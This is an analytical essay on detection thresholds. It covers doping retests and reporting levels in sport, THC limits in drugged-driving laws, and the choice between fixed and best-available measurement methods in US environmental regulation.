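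Laboratories carried out 4,800 tests during the 2008 Beijing Games. The IOC selected 1,053 samples for retesting and had counted 65 violations by its 2017 update, five from retests in 2009 and 60 from retests in 2016 (IOC, 2017). For London, ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 2,727 retests and 73 violations, 49 of which were already known by November 2017. Weightlifters accounted for 36 of the 73 and track and field athletes for 28. Most of the London cases involved steroids detected by the test for long-term metabolites. Across the two Games, the most common steroids were turinabol and stanozolol.

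About 6% of the retested Beijing samples and under 3% of the London ones led to violations. Neither figure estimates the share of athletes who doped, because officials chose samples partly by how likely they thought doping was in the athlete's sport or country.

Athletes lost 31 medals because of the London retests: eight gold, 14 silver and nine bronze. The IOC reallocated 46 medals, more than the athletes lost, because disqualifying one winner can move three other people up a place. The Juneau Empire reported that a single round of retests of Beijing samples in July 2016 implicated 23 medallists. According to the IOC, the retests also led to the suspension of 41 athletes who would have been eligible for Rio.

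### Is it fair to use a new test?

An athlete who passed every test in 2012 may think it unfair to fail one in 2016. The usual reply is that steroids were already banned, so only the proof is new. Police use DNA methods on old evidence for the same reason. The London programme followed this principle by testing only for substances prohibited in 2012. The reply is convincing for steroid users, because they knew they were breaking the rules and were counting on the test to miss the drugs.

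The case for applying a new test to an old sample is much weaker when a trace doesn't show that the athlete did anything. *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) describes the case of Brenton Rickard, an Australian who swam in a relay heat at the 2012 London Olympics. His teammates went on to win bronze in the final. In 2020 a retest of his sample found 6 ng/mL of furosemide, a diuretic. Athletes can use diuretics to dilute their urine and hide other drugs. In 2012 laboratories had to detect diuretics only from 250 ng/mL upwards, about 40 times the amount in his sample.

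Rickard thought the furosemide had come from over-the-counter medicine he took before the Games. That was plausible, because chemists have found diuretics contaminating ordinary medicines. Under strict liability, that explanation would not have cleared him, and the whole relay team would probably have lost its medals. The IOC dropped the case in August 2021, when WADA was about to stop laboratories from reporting such small amounts. By then Rickard had spent about $50,000 on lawyers, which he could not recover.

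Furosemide was already banned in 2012, so strictly speaking, only the proof was new here too. But the retest proved only that the drug was in his urine, and he may never have chosen to take it.

The reply also fails when the athlete's evidence has disappeared. Retests of Beijing samples found low levels of clenbuterol, a drug that some farmers give to livestock to promote growth. The IOC didn't pursue these cases because it would have been unfair to ask athletes to prove what meat they had eaten eight years earlier. That decision may have let some dopers go unpunished. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* recounts that the German broadcaster ARD doubted that meat could explain the positives among Jamaican athletes, given the precautions that the IOC and the team had taken over food.

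The reply also fails if the rule itself has changed. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide* explains that if WADA lowers the minimum amount of a substance that laboratories report, laboratories may not apply the new figure to samples collected before it took effect. A change that helps athletes applies at once. But this protects athletes only against changes in a written figure, and most banned substances have none. For those substances, a laboratory that buys a better instrument can still make the rule stricter for old samples without any decision by WADA.

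### What laboratories must find and what they must report

WADA's minimum required performance level is the concentration of a drug that every accredited laboratory must be able to detect. WADA also sets a separate minimum reporting level, below which a laboratory does not report a violation even if it can detect the drug.

In 2004 WADA set performance levels, but laboratories could still report smaller amounts. The outcome for an athlete could therefore depend on which laboratory tested the sample, as it once did for importers in the European Union. According to Duffy and colleagues, WADA began to reduce this inconsistency in 2009 by recommending that laboratories ignore anything below 10% of the performance level for drugs banned only in competition. It raised this threshold to 50% in 2013. Since 2022 it has published a list of reporting levels, which covered more than 30 substances by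 2023.

Six diuretics, including furosemide, have a reporting level of 20 ng/mL. WADA reasoned that a diuretic at or below that level could not hide any other drug in the sample. A limit based on what the drug does is better than one based on an instrument's sensitivity. But WADA's reasoning is less adequate in sports with weight classes, where an athlete might take a diuretic to lose water before the weigh-in and give a sample after most of the drug has gone.

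Before WADA set the level, similar findings could lead to very different outcomes. Sports Integrity Initiative (2021) compared the cases of a Brazilian race walker and an Indian boxer. Officials accepted that a product was contaminated, so they did not suspend the walker, while the boxer received a two-year ban over furosemide. Nobody had published the concentrations, so the two cases may have been less alike than they look.

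Duffy and colleagues want WADA to consider setting a minimum level for every substance on its list. Their main example is Shayna Jack, an Australian swimmer who tested positive in 2019 for Ligandrol, a muscle-building drug. An expert called the amount "pharmacologically irrelevant". Jack paid $6,000 for a hair test, which showed no long-term use, but she never found the source. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) accepted that she had not doped intentionally, but she still served a two-year ban and missed the Tokyo Olympics.

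An experiment in a 2021 German documentary suggests how hard such a source can be to find. The film-makers mixed small doses of steroids with a substance that helps them pass through the skin, then had the mixture applied to 12 men by touch. All 12 later tested positive, and one still did after 15 days. Because of the carrier substance, the experiment tested sabotage more than everyday contact, but it shows that a steroid can enter the body without the athlete swallowing anything.

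### Clenbuterol, from Contador to the reporting level

Alberto Contador won the Tour de France in 2010. A sample taken on a rest day during the race contained 50 picograms per millilitre of clenbuterol, a fortieth of the concentration that laboratories then had to be able to detect. He said the clenbuterol came from a steak from Spain. In 2012 the Court of Arbitration for Sport decided that a contaminated supplement was a more likely source than either the steak or a blood transfusion, and it took away his title and banned him for two years.

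Contaminated meat was a real problem elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that a laboratory found clenbuterol in 109 of 208 urine samples from players at the 2011 under-17 football World Cup in Mexico. Half of the teenagers are very unlikely to have been doping. Only five of the 24 teams that gave samples had no positives, and at least one of those five had been on a strict meat-free diet. The drug also turned up in 14 of 47 food samples from the teams' hotels.

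WADA's *Stakeholder Notice regarding meat contamination* (2019) explains that laboratories could report clenbuterol only as an adverse finding, without a prior investigation into whether it came from meat. In 2019 WADA changed the Code to let them report an "atypical finding" instead when the concentration is below 5 ng/mL. WADA extended this threshold to three other growth promoters in 2021, according to Sport Resolutions.

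This level works differently from the one for diuretics. A laboratory that finds 10 ng/mL of furosemide reports no violation, which normally ends the case, but if it finds 3 ng/mL of clenbuterol, it reports an atypical finding and officials investigate. ITA's *Meat Contamination* (2025) advises athletes to take precautions in China, Mexico and Guatemala, and says that the more information they can give, the easier it will be to clear them.

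Contador's reading was a hundredth of the current threshold. Today it would lead to an investigation, but that might not clear him, because he said he had eaten Spanish beef and CAS found that such beef was unlikely to be contaminated.

### The disputes since 2024

In April 2024 journalists revealed that 23 Chinese swimmers had tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a meet in January 2021. The concentrations ranged from 0.1 to 1.7 ng/mL. China's anti-doping agency had found traces of the drug in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel and closed the cases without suspending anyone or publishing the results. WADA had decided not to appeal, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics a few months later.

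The head of the US anti-doping agency accused the two bodies of a cover-up. WADA replied that it had no evidence to contradict the Chinese account, and pointed out that the amounts were consistently low and that some swimmers had gone from negative to positive and back within days, which doesn't fit a course of doping. WADA asked Eric Cottier, a former Swiss prosecutor, to review the affair. He considered it reasonable for WADA not to appeal, but criticised the Chinese agency for departing from the rules. Nobody has explained how a prescription drug got into a hotel kitchen. Contamination remains the better explanation of the test results, but the secrecy made it hard for other athletes to believe.

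A second report concerned three Chinese swimmers whose samples from 2016 and 2017 contained traces of clenbuterol. SwimSwam's *WADA Responds to New York Times Report* says WADA put the amounts at between six and 50 times below the later 5 ng/mL threshold and called the story "an attempt to politicize anti-doping". The low amounts are consistent with contaminated meat but don't prove it, because what remains of a doping dose also falls to very low levels.

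Two tennis players who were ranked first in the world during 2024 also tested positive that year. One was Jannik Sinner, whose samples contained less than 0.1 ng/mL of the steroid clostebol. His physiotherapist had treated a cut on his own finger with a spray containing the drug and then massaged Sinner. A tribunal found that Sinner bore no fault. WADA accepted his explanation but appealed, arguing that athletes are responsible for the carelessness of their staff. It sought a ban of at least a year but settled in February 2025 for three months, during which Sinner missed no Grand Slam tournament. Other players complained of favouritism. WADA replied that a one-year ban would have been too harsh given the facts of the case.

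Iga Świątek tested positive for trimetazidine at 0.05 ng/mL. Tennis authorities traced the drug to a contaminated batch of melatonin, which she took for sleep, and banned her for a month. WADA's experts found the explanation plausible, and the agency did not appeal.

| Athlete | Drug and concentration | Accepted source | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contador (2010) | Clenbuterol, 0.05 ng/mL | Probably a supplement | 2 years |
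| 23 swimmers (2021) | Trimetazidine, 0.1–1.7 ng/mL | Hotel kitchen | None |
| Sinner (2024) | Clostebol, under 0.1 ng/mL | Physiotherapist's hands | 3 months |
| Świątek (2024) | Trimetazidine, 0.05 ng/mL | Melatonin tablets | 1 month |

Longer bans did not correspond to higher concentrations. Świątek had less trimetazidine in her sample than any of the swimmers but received a longer ban, because she had chosen to take the tablets and the swimmers had only eaten at their hotel. That distinction is defensible, but a system that depends on tracing the source favours athletes who can quickly pay for lawyers and laboratory tests. Jack's concentration was also very low.

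### Hiding the end of a real dose

A higher reporting level would spare more athletes exposed through contamination, but it would also shorten the time in which a test can catch a doper. In a hypothetical example, a drug's concentration in urine halves every day. A dose large enough to improve performance produces 64 ng/mL at first, and a contaminated meal produces 0.5 ng/mL.

| Laboratory reports anything above | Real dose reported for | Contaminated meal reported for |
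|---|---|---|
| 0.05 ng/mL | 10.3 days | 3.3 days |
| 0.5 ng/mL | 7 days | Never |
| 5 ng/mL | 3.7 days | Never |

If officials test the doper once, on a random day in the 20 days after the dose, the chance of a report is 52% at a level of 0.05 ng/mL, 35% at 0.5 ng/mL and 18% at 5 ng/mL. The first increase already protects everyone who ate the meal, so the second reduces detection without protecting anyone else. Each tenfold increase shortens the detection window by 3.3 half-lives, which would be nearly 17 days for a drug with a five-day half-life.

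A high reporting level can also allow small, regular doses to go unreported. If each daily dose of the invented drug adds 2 ng/mL, the concentration never rises above 4 ng/mL, and a laboratory with a reporting level of 5 ng/mL would never report it. Whether such doses would help the athlete depends on the drug, and researchers can't ethically run many of the trials needed to find out.

A single result below the level, such as 0.25 ng/mL, could come from a contaminated meal yesterday or a real dose eight days ago. An earlier sample can distinguish between them. If the athlete had taken the real dose, the concentration three days earlier would have been 2 ng/mL, so a negative test on that day rules it out. In practice the calculation is rougher, because urine becomes more dilute when people drink more and bodies clear drugs at different speeds.

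Duffy and colleagues suggest that laboratories report amounts below the level as atypical findings, so that officials can investigate and test the athlete again. The clenbuterol rule already works this way. Following up these amounts takes more effort than leaving them unreported, and an innocent athlete may have an anxious few weeks, but it keeps information that would be lost with a simple cut-off. This approach makes most sense for drugs that help an athlete long after the dose, such as steroids.

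### What changes in January 2027

The 2027 Code keeps strict liability and mainly changes the penalties. Under the old Code, a ban for a contaminated product could be reduced to a reprimand, but this reduction didn't cover contamination through contact with another person. According to *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, athletes in those cases faced no ban if they bore no fault at all, and otherwise a ban of 12 to 24 months. Sinner's three-month ban, which was below that range, came from a settlement. The new Code extends the reduction to any "contaminated source", including food, shared objects and physical contact.

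Athletes who can't identify the source get a narrower concession. For drugs such as steroids, the usual four-year ban can fall to two years if reliable scientific evidence shows that the result is incompatible with intentional use. A comment in the Code gives examples of such evidence, such as a tiny amount together with metabolites that point to very recent intake, or other samples showing that the trace was not left over from a larger dose. Bird & Bird note that the Code calls this route the "narrowest of corridors". Under the Code, if one intake causes several positive tests over time, the later ones don't count as new offences.

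The case of the 23 swimmers led to another change. An anti-doping agency that wants to drop a case outside the normal process must first notify the athlete, impose any mandatory suspension and obtain a written opinion from an independent expert. The agency can still reject the expert's advice, but other parties can appeal, and it may have to pay their costs if it turns out to be wrong.

WADA has reason to be cautious because, according to its guide, many doped athletes also blame contamination. The guide says that of the roughly 3,000 cases WADA reviewed each year from 2021 to 2024, fewer than 19 on average ended in a finding of no fault. Innocent positives may be more common than that, because an athlete normally has to prove the source of the substance to get such a finding. Jack could not prove the source, and under the 2027 Code her ban would probably still be two years.

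## When detecting a substance does not show the harm: cannabis and driving

An athlete with a trace of a steroid in their urine has broken a rule about the steroid itself, but drugged-driving laws are meant to keep people off the road while a drug makes them dangerous. Traces of cannabis can stay in a driver's blood for days or weeks after the effects have worn off, yet in some places those traces are enough for a conviction.

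### Three kinds of law

Every US state bans driving while impaired by drugs. Under these laws, prosecutors must show that the drug affected the driver, using evidence such as swerving or slurred speech. Some states also have "per se" laws, which set a limit for the amount of a drug in the blood, like the usual 0.08% limit for alcohol. A driver over the limit is guilty however well they drove. Other states have a zero-tolerance standard, so driving with any detectable amount of the drug is an offence, and many of these states also ban driving with its metabolites in the body.

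Tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) is the intoxicating compound in cannabis. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Drugged Driving* (2025) lists ten states with zero tolerance for THC and seven with numerical limits. The other 33 rely on proof of impairment. The Governors Highway Safety Association's *Drug-Impaired Driving* counts 14 zero-tolerance states, ten of which also cover THC metabolites, and four states with limits. It lists Colorado separately because a jury there may infer impairment from 5 ng/mL of THC but the driver can dispute that inference.

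The counts differ partly because a very low limit is hard to tell from zero. Pennsylvania's limit is 1 ng/mL, according to Marijuana Policy Project's *DUID and Medical Marijuana*, yet the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association classes the state as zero-tolerance. The association also classes Arizona as zero-tolerance, and Arizona still has a zero-tolerance statute. But the measure that legalised cannabis there in 2020 also required proof of at least slight impairment, and Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalisation, counts Arizona among the impairment states.

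In 2015 England and Wales introduced a limit for drivers of 2 ng/mL of THC in whole blood. *Cannabis im Straßenverkehr* (2022), a factsheet from the cannabis company Sanity Group, notes that an expert panel had proposed 5 ng/mL in 2013. The British government called its policy zero tolerance and chose a figure just high enough to rule out accidental exposure. Australian states generally make it an offence to drive with any detectable THC, and police test drivers' saliva at the roadside. In 2024 Germany raised its limit from 1.0 to 3.5 ng/mL, measured in serum, the liquid part of clotted blood. Serum usually contains one and a half to two times as much THC as whole blood, so the German limit is roughly the same as the British one.

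### How THC leaves the blood

Alcohol is usually undetectable a day or two after the last drink, and its concentration in the blood is a reasonable guide to how drunk someone is. THC dissolves in fat, so it moves quickly out of the blood into the brain and other tissues. In frequent users it builds up in body fat, which slowly releases it back into the blood.

Brands, Zaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, measured THC in volunteers' blood and its effects on their simulated driving. After the volunteers smoked cannabis with 22% THC, their blood contained an average of 30 ng/mL at five minutes, 9 at half an hour, 4 at an hour and a half and 0.35 at six hours. The concentration more than halved between the tests at 30 and 90 minutes, but the effect on their driving was about the same at both times.

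In frequent users, the last of the THC takes much longer to disappear. Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025), in *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes*, asked 190 regular users to abstain for at least 48 hours and then tested their blood. Of these users, 43% had at least 0.5 ng/mL of THC, the lowest level the method could reliably measure. A limit of 2 ng/mL would have failed 24% of them, and a limit of 5 ng/mL would have failed 5%. One woman who reported two and a half days without cannabis had 16.2 ng/mL. She then smoked some in the laboratory, and five hours later her level had fallen back to 16.5, which suggests that this was her normal level.

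The body turns THC first into hydroxy-THC, which is also intoxicating, and then into carboxy-THC, which isn't. Carboxy-THC can stay in the body for about four weeks after a single period of use, according to expert evidence summarised in Casebriefs' *Arizona ex rel. Montgomery v. Harris*.

### One driver on three days

In this example, a frequent user smokes one evening and then stops. The concentrations below are invented but plausible. An older test can detect either compound in whole blood at 1 ng/mL, and a newer test can detect either at 0.1 ng/mL.

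| | 2 hours later | 2 days later | 2 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| THC | 4 ng/mL | 0.8 ng/mL | 0.2 ng/mL |
| Carboxy-THC | 40 ng/mL | 12 ng/mL | 2 ng/mL |
| Law requiring proof of impairment | Guilty if police can prove it | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Limit of 2 ng/mL THC | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Ban on any THC | Guilty | Guilty with the newer test only | Guilty with the newer test only |
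| Ban on any THC or metabolite | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Under the ban on any THC, switching to the newer test turns a legal drive into an offence, although the driver is no more dangerous. Under the ban on metabolites, even the older test can still detect enough carboxy-THC after two weeks to convict this driver. If the carboxy-THC keeps falling at the same rate, the older test will detect it until about day 19 and the newer one until about day 34.

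The numerical limit gives the most sensible results here, but this is partly because of the numbers chosen. With a limit of 5 ng/mL, the driver could legally drive two hours after smoking. A quarter of the regular users that Fitzgerald and colleagues tested would have been over the 2 ng/mL limit after two days.

### Does more THC in the blood mean worse driving?

In *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety*, a randomised trial, Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2022) gave each of 191 regular cannabis users a cigarette containing 5.9% THC, 13.4% THC or almost none. The volunteers smoked as much as they would at home and drove a simulator four times over the next four and a half hours. The researchers combined swerving, changes in speed and other errors into one score.

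Cannabis made driving worse. Compared with the placebo group, the THC group's driving score worsened by 0.59 standard deviations after half an hour and 0.55 after an hour and a half. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant at three and a half hours, and was gone an hour later. But among those who had smoked THC, the amount in their blood at half an hour was barely correlated with their driving (r = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The heaviest users had about five times as much THC in their blood as the lightest, but drove no worse.

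Brands and colleagues did find that drivers with more THC in their blood wandered more within the lane and braked later. Their 35 volunteers each drove after smoking four strengths of cannabis, from placebo to 22% THC. After the strongest, the extra weaving was about what an earlier study had found at 0.08% alcohol. But the link was weak at the levels that laws use. Each extra ng/mL of THC was associated with about a quarter of a centimetre more weaving, so 5 ng/mL would predict 1.2 cm, half of what the earlier study found at 0.05% alcohol.

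The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Brands and colleagues mostly compared people with themselves on different days, including days on placebo. Someone who smokes more may well drive worse than usual, but a court has only one blood sample from a stranger. It can't tell whether 4 ng/mL is a heavy user's normal level or what remains an hour and a half after a strong joint.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also compared their volunteers' driving before anyone smoked, when they should have recovered from any earlier use. Those above 0.5, 2 or 5 ng/mL drove no worse than those below. Most of these volunteers were also in the 2022 trial, so the result doesn't independently support it. Only ten drivers were above 5 ng/mL, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. The effect of having just smoked was smaller than that. The comparison at 0.5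 ng/mL, with 79 drivers above that level and 108 below, could have detected a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

Zakala, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Driving by frequent cannabis users ‘the morning after’*, tested 65 frequent users 12 to 15 hours after smoking and compared them with 65 people who had not used cannabis for at least a month. The users had an average of 2.8 ng/mL of THC in their blood, and their driving was not significantly worse on any measure. The researchers did not assign people to use cannabis, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some earlier studies did find problems the next day. In one, users with more than 2 or 5 ng/mL drove more slowly and were worse at following another car.

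Together, these studies show that a blood THC level is a poor test of impairment. A very high reading usually means that the driver smoked recently and is therefore more likely to be impaired, but a reading of a few ng/mL could come from an impaired driver or a sober one. Police also tend to take blood at the station, sometimes hours after the stop, according to Clinical Laboratory News. By then, a driver who was over the limit may be under it.

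### Crashes

Simulators can't show how many people cannabis kills on real roads, but Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise several studies of actual crashes. A US government study of 3,000 crashes compared drivers who had crashed with others who hadn't. After adjusting for other differences, it found that drivers with detectable THC had the same odds of crashing as those without. Another analysis pooled many studies and found that the odds were 1.32 times as high for cannabis users. By comparison, a driver with 0.08% blood alcohol has 13 times the usual odds of a fatal crash, according to one estimate.

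A Canadian study that looked at who had caused each crash found no increase in risk below 5 ng/mL of THC. Above that level, the odds of being responsible were 1.74 times as high, but the result was not statistically significant, so it is compatible with either an increased risk or none.

Like the zero-tolerance laws, many of these studies treat all drivers with THC in their blood as affected by cannabis, even those who are sober. If half of the drivers who test positive are still high and have twice the normal crash risk, while the other half are sober and have a normal risk, the measured risk will be 1.5 times normal. That is too low for the first half and too high for the second. So a low average doesn't show that driving an hour after smoking is safe, and the simulator trials suggest that it isn't.

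### Arizona and the inactive metabolite

Arizona made it a crime to drive with a listed drug "or its metabolite" in the body. Police stopped Hrach Shilgevorkyan for speeding and an unsafe lane change, and a blood test found carboxy-THC. Prosecutors charged him with driving while impaired and with having the metabolite in his body. A lower court dismissed the second charge, but in 2013 the court of appeals sided with the prosecutors. It called the law a "flat ban" that covered all such substances, "whether capable of causing impairment or not", as AlterNet (2013) reported.

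The state's laboratory could have tested for hydroxy-THC, the intoxicating metabolite. According to Casebriefs, it tested for carboxy-THC instead because hydroxy-THC doesn't stay in the blood for long. But because it leaves the blood quickly, hydroxy-THC would have been better evidence that a driver was still affected.

In *State ex rel. Montgomery v. Harris* (2014), the Arizona Supreme Court ruled four to one for the driver, Shilgevorkyan. The majority found the word "metabolite" ambiguous and limited it to metabolites that can cause impairment. They reasoned that a broader reading would lead to "absurd results", because a driver would be guilty no matter how long the substance had been in the body or whether it had any effect. According to Fischer's *State Supreme Court Changes Marijuana DUI Regulations* (2014), the prosecution's own expert had conceded that the metabolite carboxy-THC does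 not impair anyone.

Justice Timmer dissented. She thought the wording was clear, and Claims Journal's *Arizona High Court Rules on Marijuana DUI law* (2014) quotes her view that the broad ban helped the state to "enhance detection and prosecution of drugged driving". Her reading of the text is at least as natural as the majority's, since carboxy-THC is a metabolite of THC. The judges in the Delaney cases had faced a similar choice and enforced the law as written, even though they thought the risk trivial. But they had an estimate showing some risk, and Arizona's prosecutors had none for carboxy-THC.

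The decision left the ban on THC itself in place. Until the 2020 measure, an Arizona driver with 0.5 ng/mL of THC remaining from weekend use could still be guilty.

### Germany's move to 3.5

Germany's old limit of 1.0 ng/mL came from the courts. They had decided that a trace was not enough and that the amount had to make impairment at least possible, but in practice they used a figure that an expert commission had based on what laboratories could measure. Koßmann (2024) told a parliamentary committee in *Stellungnahme von Direktor und Professor Dr. Ingo Koßmann* that this was purely an analytical value. He said it showed that someone had used cannabis, whereas road law needed a limit based on danger.

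In December 2023, a few months before Germany partly legalised cannabis, the transport ministry set up a panel of experts to find such a limit. The panel couldn't find an amount of THC equivalent to the country's 0.05% alcohol limit. According to heise online's *Partial legalization of cannabis*, it proposed 3.5 ng/mL, a level at which it thought an effect on safety was "not far-fetched" and comparable to that of 0.02% alcohol. It relied on research that had found the first signs of impairment between 2 and 5 ng/mL. Parliament adopted the figure in June 2024. Drivers who exceed it normally face a €500 fine and a one-month ban, and they may not combine cannabis with alcohol.

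The toxicologist Musshoff objected that the figure rested mainly on a single source that was 18 years old, and that raising the limit just as cannabis became legal would make the drug seem harmless. He also pointed out that nobody could tell users how long to wait before driving. That last objection applies more strongly to the old limit, since a frequent user would have to wait longer and would be just as unsure when it was safe to drive.

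Ludwig, Küpper and colleagues (2025), in *Cannabis in road traffic*, looked for a better limit using 740 German police cases. Drivers who showed clear signs of impairment had a median of 6.8 ng/mL of THC in serum and the others had 5.4, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them. About a third of the drivers suspected only of exceeding the old limit would have been legal under the new one. The new limit is therefore a compromise, consistent with the evidence but not the only limit that would be. Because it is a fixed concentration, it won't become stricter as tests detect smaller amounts, as a ban on any trace would.

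### The case for zero

Supporters of zero tolerance can fairly say that proving impairment is hard. Colorado had 122 officers with specialist training in 2022, but they did only 138 evaluations, covering fewer than 1% of the state's impaired-driving cases, according to Every Brain Matters (2025), a group that campaigns against cannabis. In one experiment described in Clinical Laboratory News, trained officers wrongly judged 49% of people who had smoked a placebo to be impaired.

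A chemical test can help correct such mistakes. When the researchers also required at least 2 ng/mL of THC in saliva, none of the placebo group counted as impaired. But those volunteers had been told to abstain for two days. The frequent users Zakala and colleagues tested the morning after still averaged 31 ng/mL in their saliva, so this check would not have cleared many of them. A blood or saliva test is most useful for ruling cannabis out, and a positive result still needs to be supported by evidence of how the person was driving.

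Zero tolerance might also deter people from driving after smoking, but the best evidence for this is thin. Marijuana Policy Project cites a 2012 study by the economists Anderson and Rees, who found that per se drug laws had "no discernible impact on traffic fatalities". That doesn't rule out a modest effect. But a law deters dangerous driving best when people can obey it by not driving while high. A frequent user who waits two days can still fail a zero-tolerance test, so frequent users have less legal reason to wait.

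A third argument is that the only safe limit for THC is zero, since nobody has found a valid one. Regulators reasoned similarly about chloramphenicol in shrimp. With cannabis, however, researchers can test people with small amounts of THC in a driving simulator, and most have found no clear impairment a day or two after use. The argument fails altogether for carboxy-THC, which is not intoxicating.

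GHSA justifies zero tolerance differently, arguing that if using a drug is illegal, it is reasonable to ban driving after using it. The blood test then serves as evidence of drug use, much as residues in shrimp can be evidence that a farmer used a banned antibiotic. This is a coherent reason for zero tolerance for cocaine, but not for cannabis in places where adults may legally smoke it on Friday and drive to work on Monday.

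The argument for a lower limit is stronger for new drivers, who have less experience to help them compensate if a drug slows them down. Germany kept the 1.0 limit for drivers under 21 and those in their first two years with a licence, and Ludwig and colleagues support this. In their cases, the drivers with clear signs of impairment were younger (median age 24, compared with 28). That is a reason to worry about young people driving high, but it doesn't show that THC left over from last week is more dangerous in a 20-year-old. For a regular user, the lower limit may mean giving up either cannabis or driving for two years.

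Bus and lorry drivers can do more damage in a single crash, so their employers may reasonably forbid any cannabis use. Carboxy-THC would be good evidence that a driver had broken that rule, because the rule is about use. Sports officials face a related choice when they set reporting levels for traces that may not have helped an athlete. But losing a job for breaking an employer's rule is different from a criminal conviction for drugged driving, which publicly labels the driver as having been a danger on the road.

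## Fixing the measurement method or using the best one available

A court can apply Germany's fixed limit for THC only if it knows which blood tests to accept, and every limit depends on a similar choice. A rule can name a fixed reference method, whose result counts even when better methods exist, as the FDA did when it approved the mouse test for DES. It can instead require the best method available at the time, so that the standard may shift whenever chemists invent a better one. The FDA once leaned towards the best available test for animal drugs, but the Justice Department concluded in 1995 that the law didn't require it.

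US water-pollution law mostly fixes the measurement method. A factory or sewage works that discharges into a river needs a permit under the Clean Water Act and must usually test its wastewater by a procedure on the EPA's approved list. In the 1996 Code of Federal Regulations, *Title 40 CFR 136.3* adopted these procedures "as they exist on the day of approval". If the organisation that wrote a procedure later improved it, the new version didn't count until the EPA approved it.

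### Quantities that exist only relative to a method

Mercury is an element, so two good methods should agree on how much of it a sample contains. Other quantities have no true value independent of the test used to measure them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) calls such a quantity a "method-defined analyte" and gives oil and grease, suspended solids and turbidity as examples.

Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of sewage pollution, also works this way. A laboratory seals a water sample in a bottle and keeps it in the dark at 20°C for five days. Bacteria use up oxygen as they break down the waste, and the test result is the drop in dissolved oxygen. But the bacteria haven't finished after five days. If they break down a fifth of the remaining waste each day, they will have broken down 67% of the original amount after five days and 89% after ten. A sample that uses 30 milligrams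 of oxygen per litre in five days would use about 40 in ten.

Neither the five-day nor the ten-day figure is more correct. A limit of 30 means 30 as measured by the five-day test. If a regulator switched to a ten-day test and kept the limit at 30, a sewage works that had barely met it would have to remove another quarter of its remaining waste.

### A new solvent for oil and grease

To measure oil and grease, a laboratory shakes wastewater with a solvent, separates the solvent, evaporates it and weighs what is left. Anything the solvent dissolves and leaves behind counts as oil and grease, which can include soap. For years the solvent was CFC-113, a form of Freon that damages the ozone layer. In 1990 Congress ordered an end to its production, and EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Oil and Grease* (1999) approved a method that uses hexane instead. More than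 10,000 permits contained a limit for oil and grease.

Suppose a cannery's limit is 15 milligrams per litre and its wastewater measures 14 when tested with Freon. If hexane dissolves 10% more from the same water, the result rises to 15.4, and the cannery violates its permit without having changed anything. If hexane dissolves 10% less, the result is 12.6, and the cannery can legally discharge more than before.

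The EPA found that hexane extracted 96% as much as Freon on average. It called the difference statistically insignificant because a single measurement could easily be off by 10%. This argument is weak, since an average over many samples is much more precise than one measurement. A study of laboratory performance in 1997 gives better evidence that the two solvents extract similar amounts. Results averaged 11.4 milligrams per litre with both Freon (1,101 results) and hexane (353 results), and with so many results, chance could hide a difference of only about 0.3 milligrams per litre.

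Results at a particular plant may differ from the average, though, because wastewaters contain different things. The two solvents gave similar results for petroleum, but the EPA accepted that some discharges might give higher or lower readings with hexane. It recommended switching without adjustment in most cases, but let permit writers add a conversion factor where the change affected compliance. If hexane gave 1.1 times the Freon result at the cannery, a limit of 16.5 would be as strict as the old limit of 15.

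To find the factor, EPA (2000) suggested testing samples from at least seven days, three times with each solvent, for a total of 42 analyses. If each measurement has an independent error of 10%, these analyses determine the ratio to within about 6%. The agency advised laboratories to change only the solvent during the comparison. Some laboratories wanted to replace the shaking with a cartridge that traps the oil, and one laboratory had found that this change alone significantly affected the results for three of four discharges.

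The comparison was possible only while laboratories still had Freon, so plants that expected trouble had to run their tests before stocks ran out. The EPA had planned to allow new supplies for laboratories until 2005, but its lawyers concluded in 1999 that the law didn't permit this, so production and imports had to stop by January 2000. The agency withdrew the Freon methods in March 2007, according to its *Oil and Grease Measurements*.

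### Measuring the same thing for decades

The method for measuring fine particles in air is fixed in large part to keep results comparable. Since 1997 the EPA has limited PM2.5, particles less than about 2.5 micrometres across. Its reference method draws air for 24 hours through a device that removes larger particles, then through a filter that collects the rest. A laboratory weighs the filter before and after sampling, at a controlled temperature and humidity.

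The filter method misses some particles. Ammonium nitrate, for example, can evaporate from the filter before anyone weighs it. An instrument that captured everything would measure the air more accurately, but it could make the legal limit stricter than the evidence behind it, because researchers linked illness and death to filter measurements. If they found harm where filters read 10 micrograms per cubic metre and the air actually contained 11, a limit of 10 on the more complete instrument would correspond to about 9 on the filter.

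A change of method can also hide a trend. If pollution falls by 10% over a decade and the new instruments read 10% higher than the old ones, the published figures will fall by only 1%.

Filters are slow, and cities want hourly readings, so the EPA also approves "equivalent" methods. To get approval, a manufacturer runs its instrument beside reference samplers at several sites with different climates and types of pollution. For automatic monitors, the line that best fits the paired readings must have a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, and the EPA limits the line's offset and requires a close correlation. Because the filter is the reference, the instrument has to match the filter's readings even where they are wrong.

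A monitor that passes these trials may still disagree with filter measurements at some sites. The Teledyne T640, a widely used optical monitor, won approval but then read higher than filters at many sites. In 2024 the EPA corrected years of T640 data, which was possible because enough filter samplers were still running beside the monitors.

### Mercury at 200 parts per trillion and at 0.5

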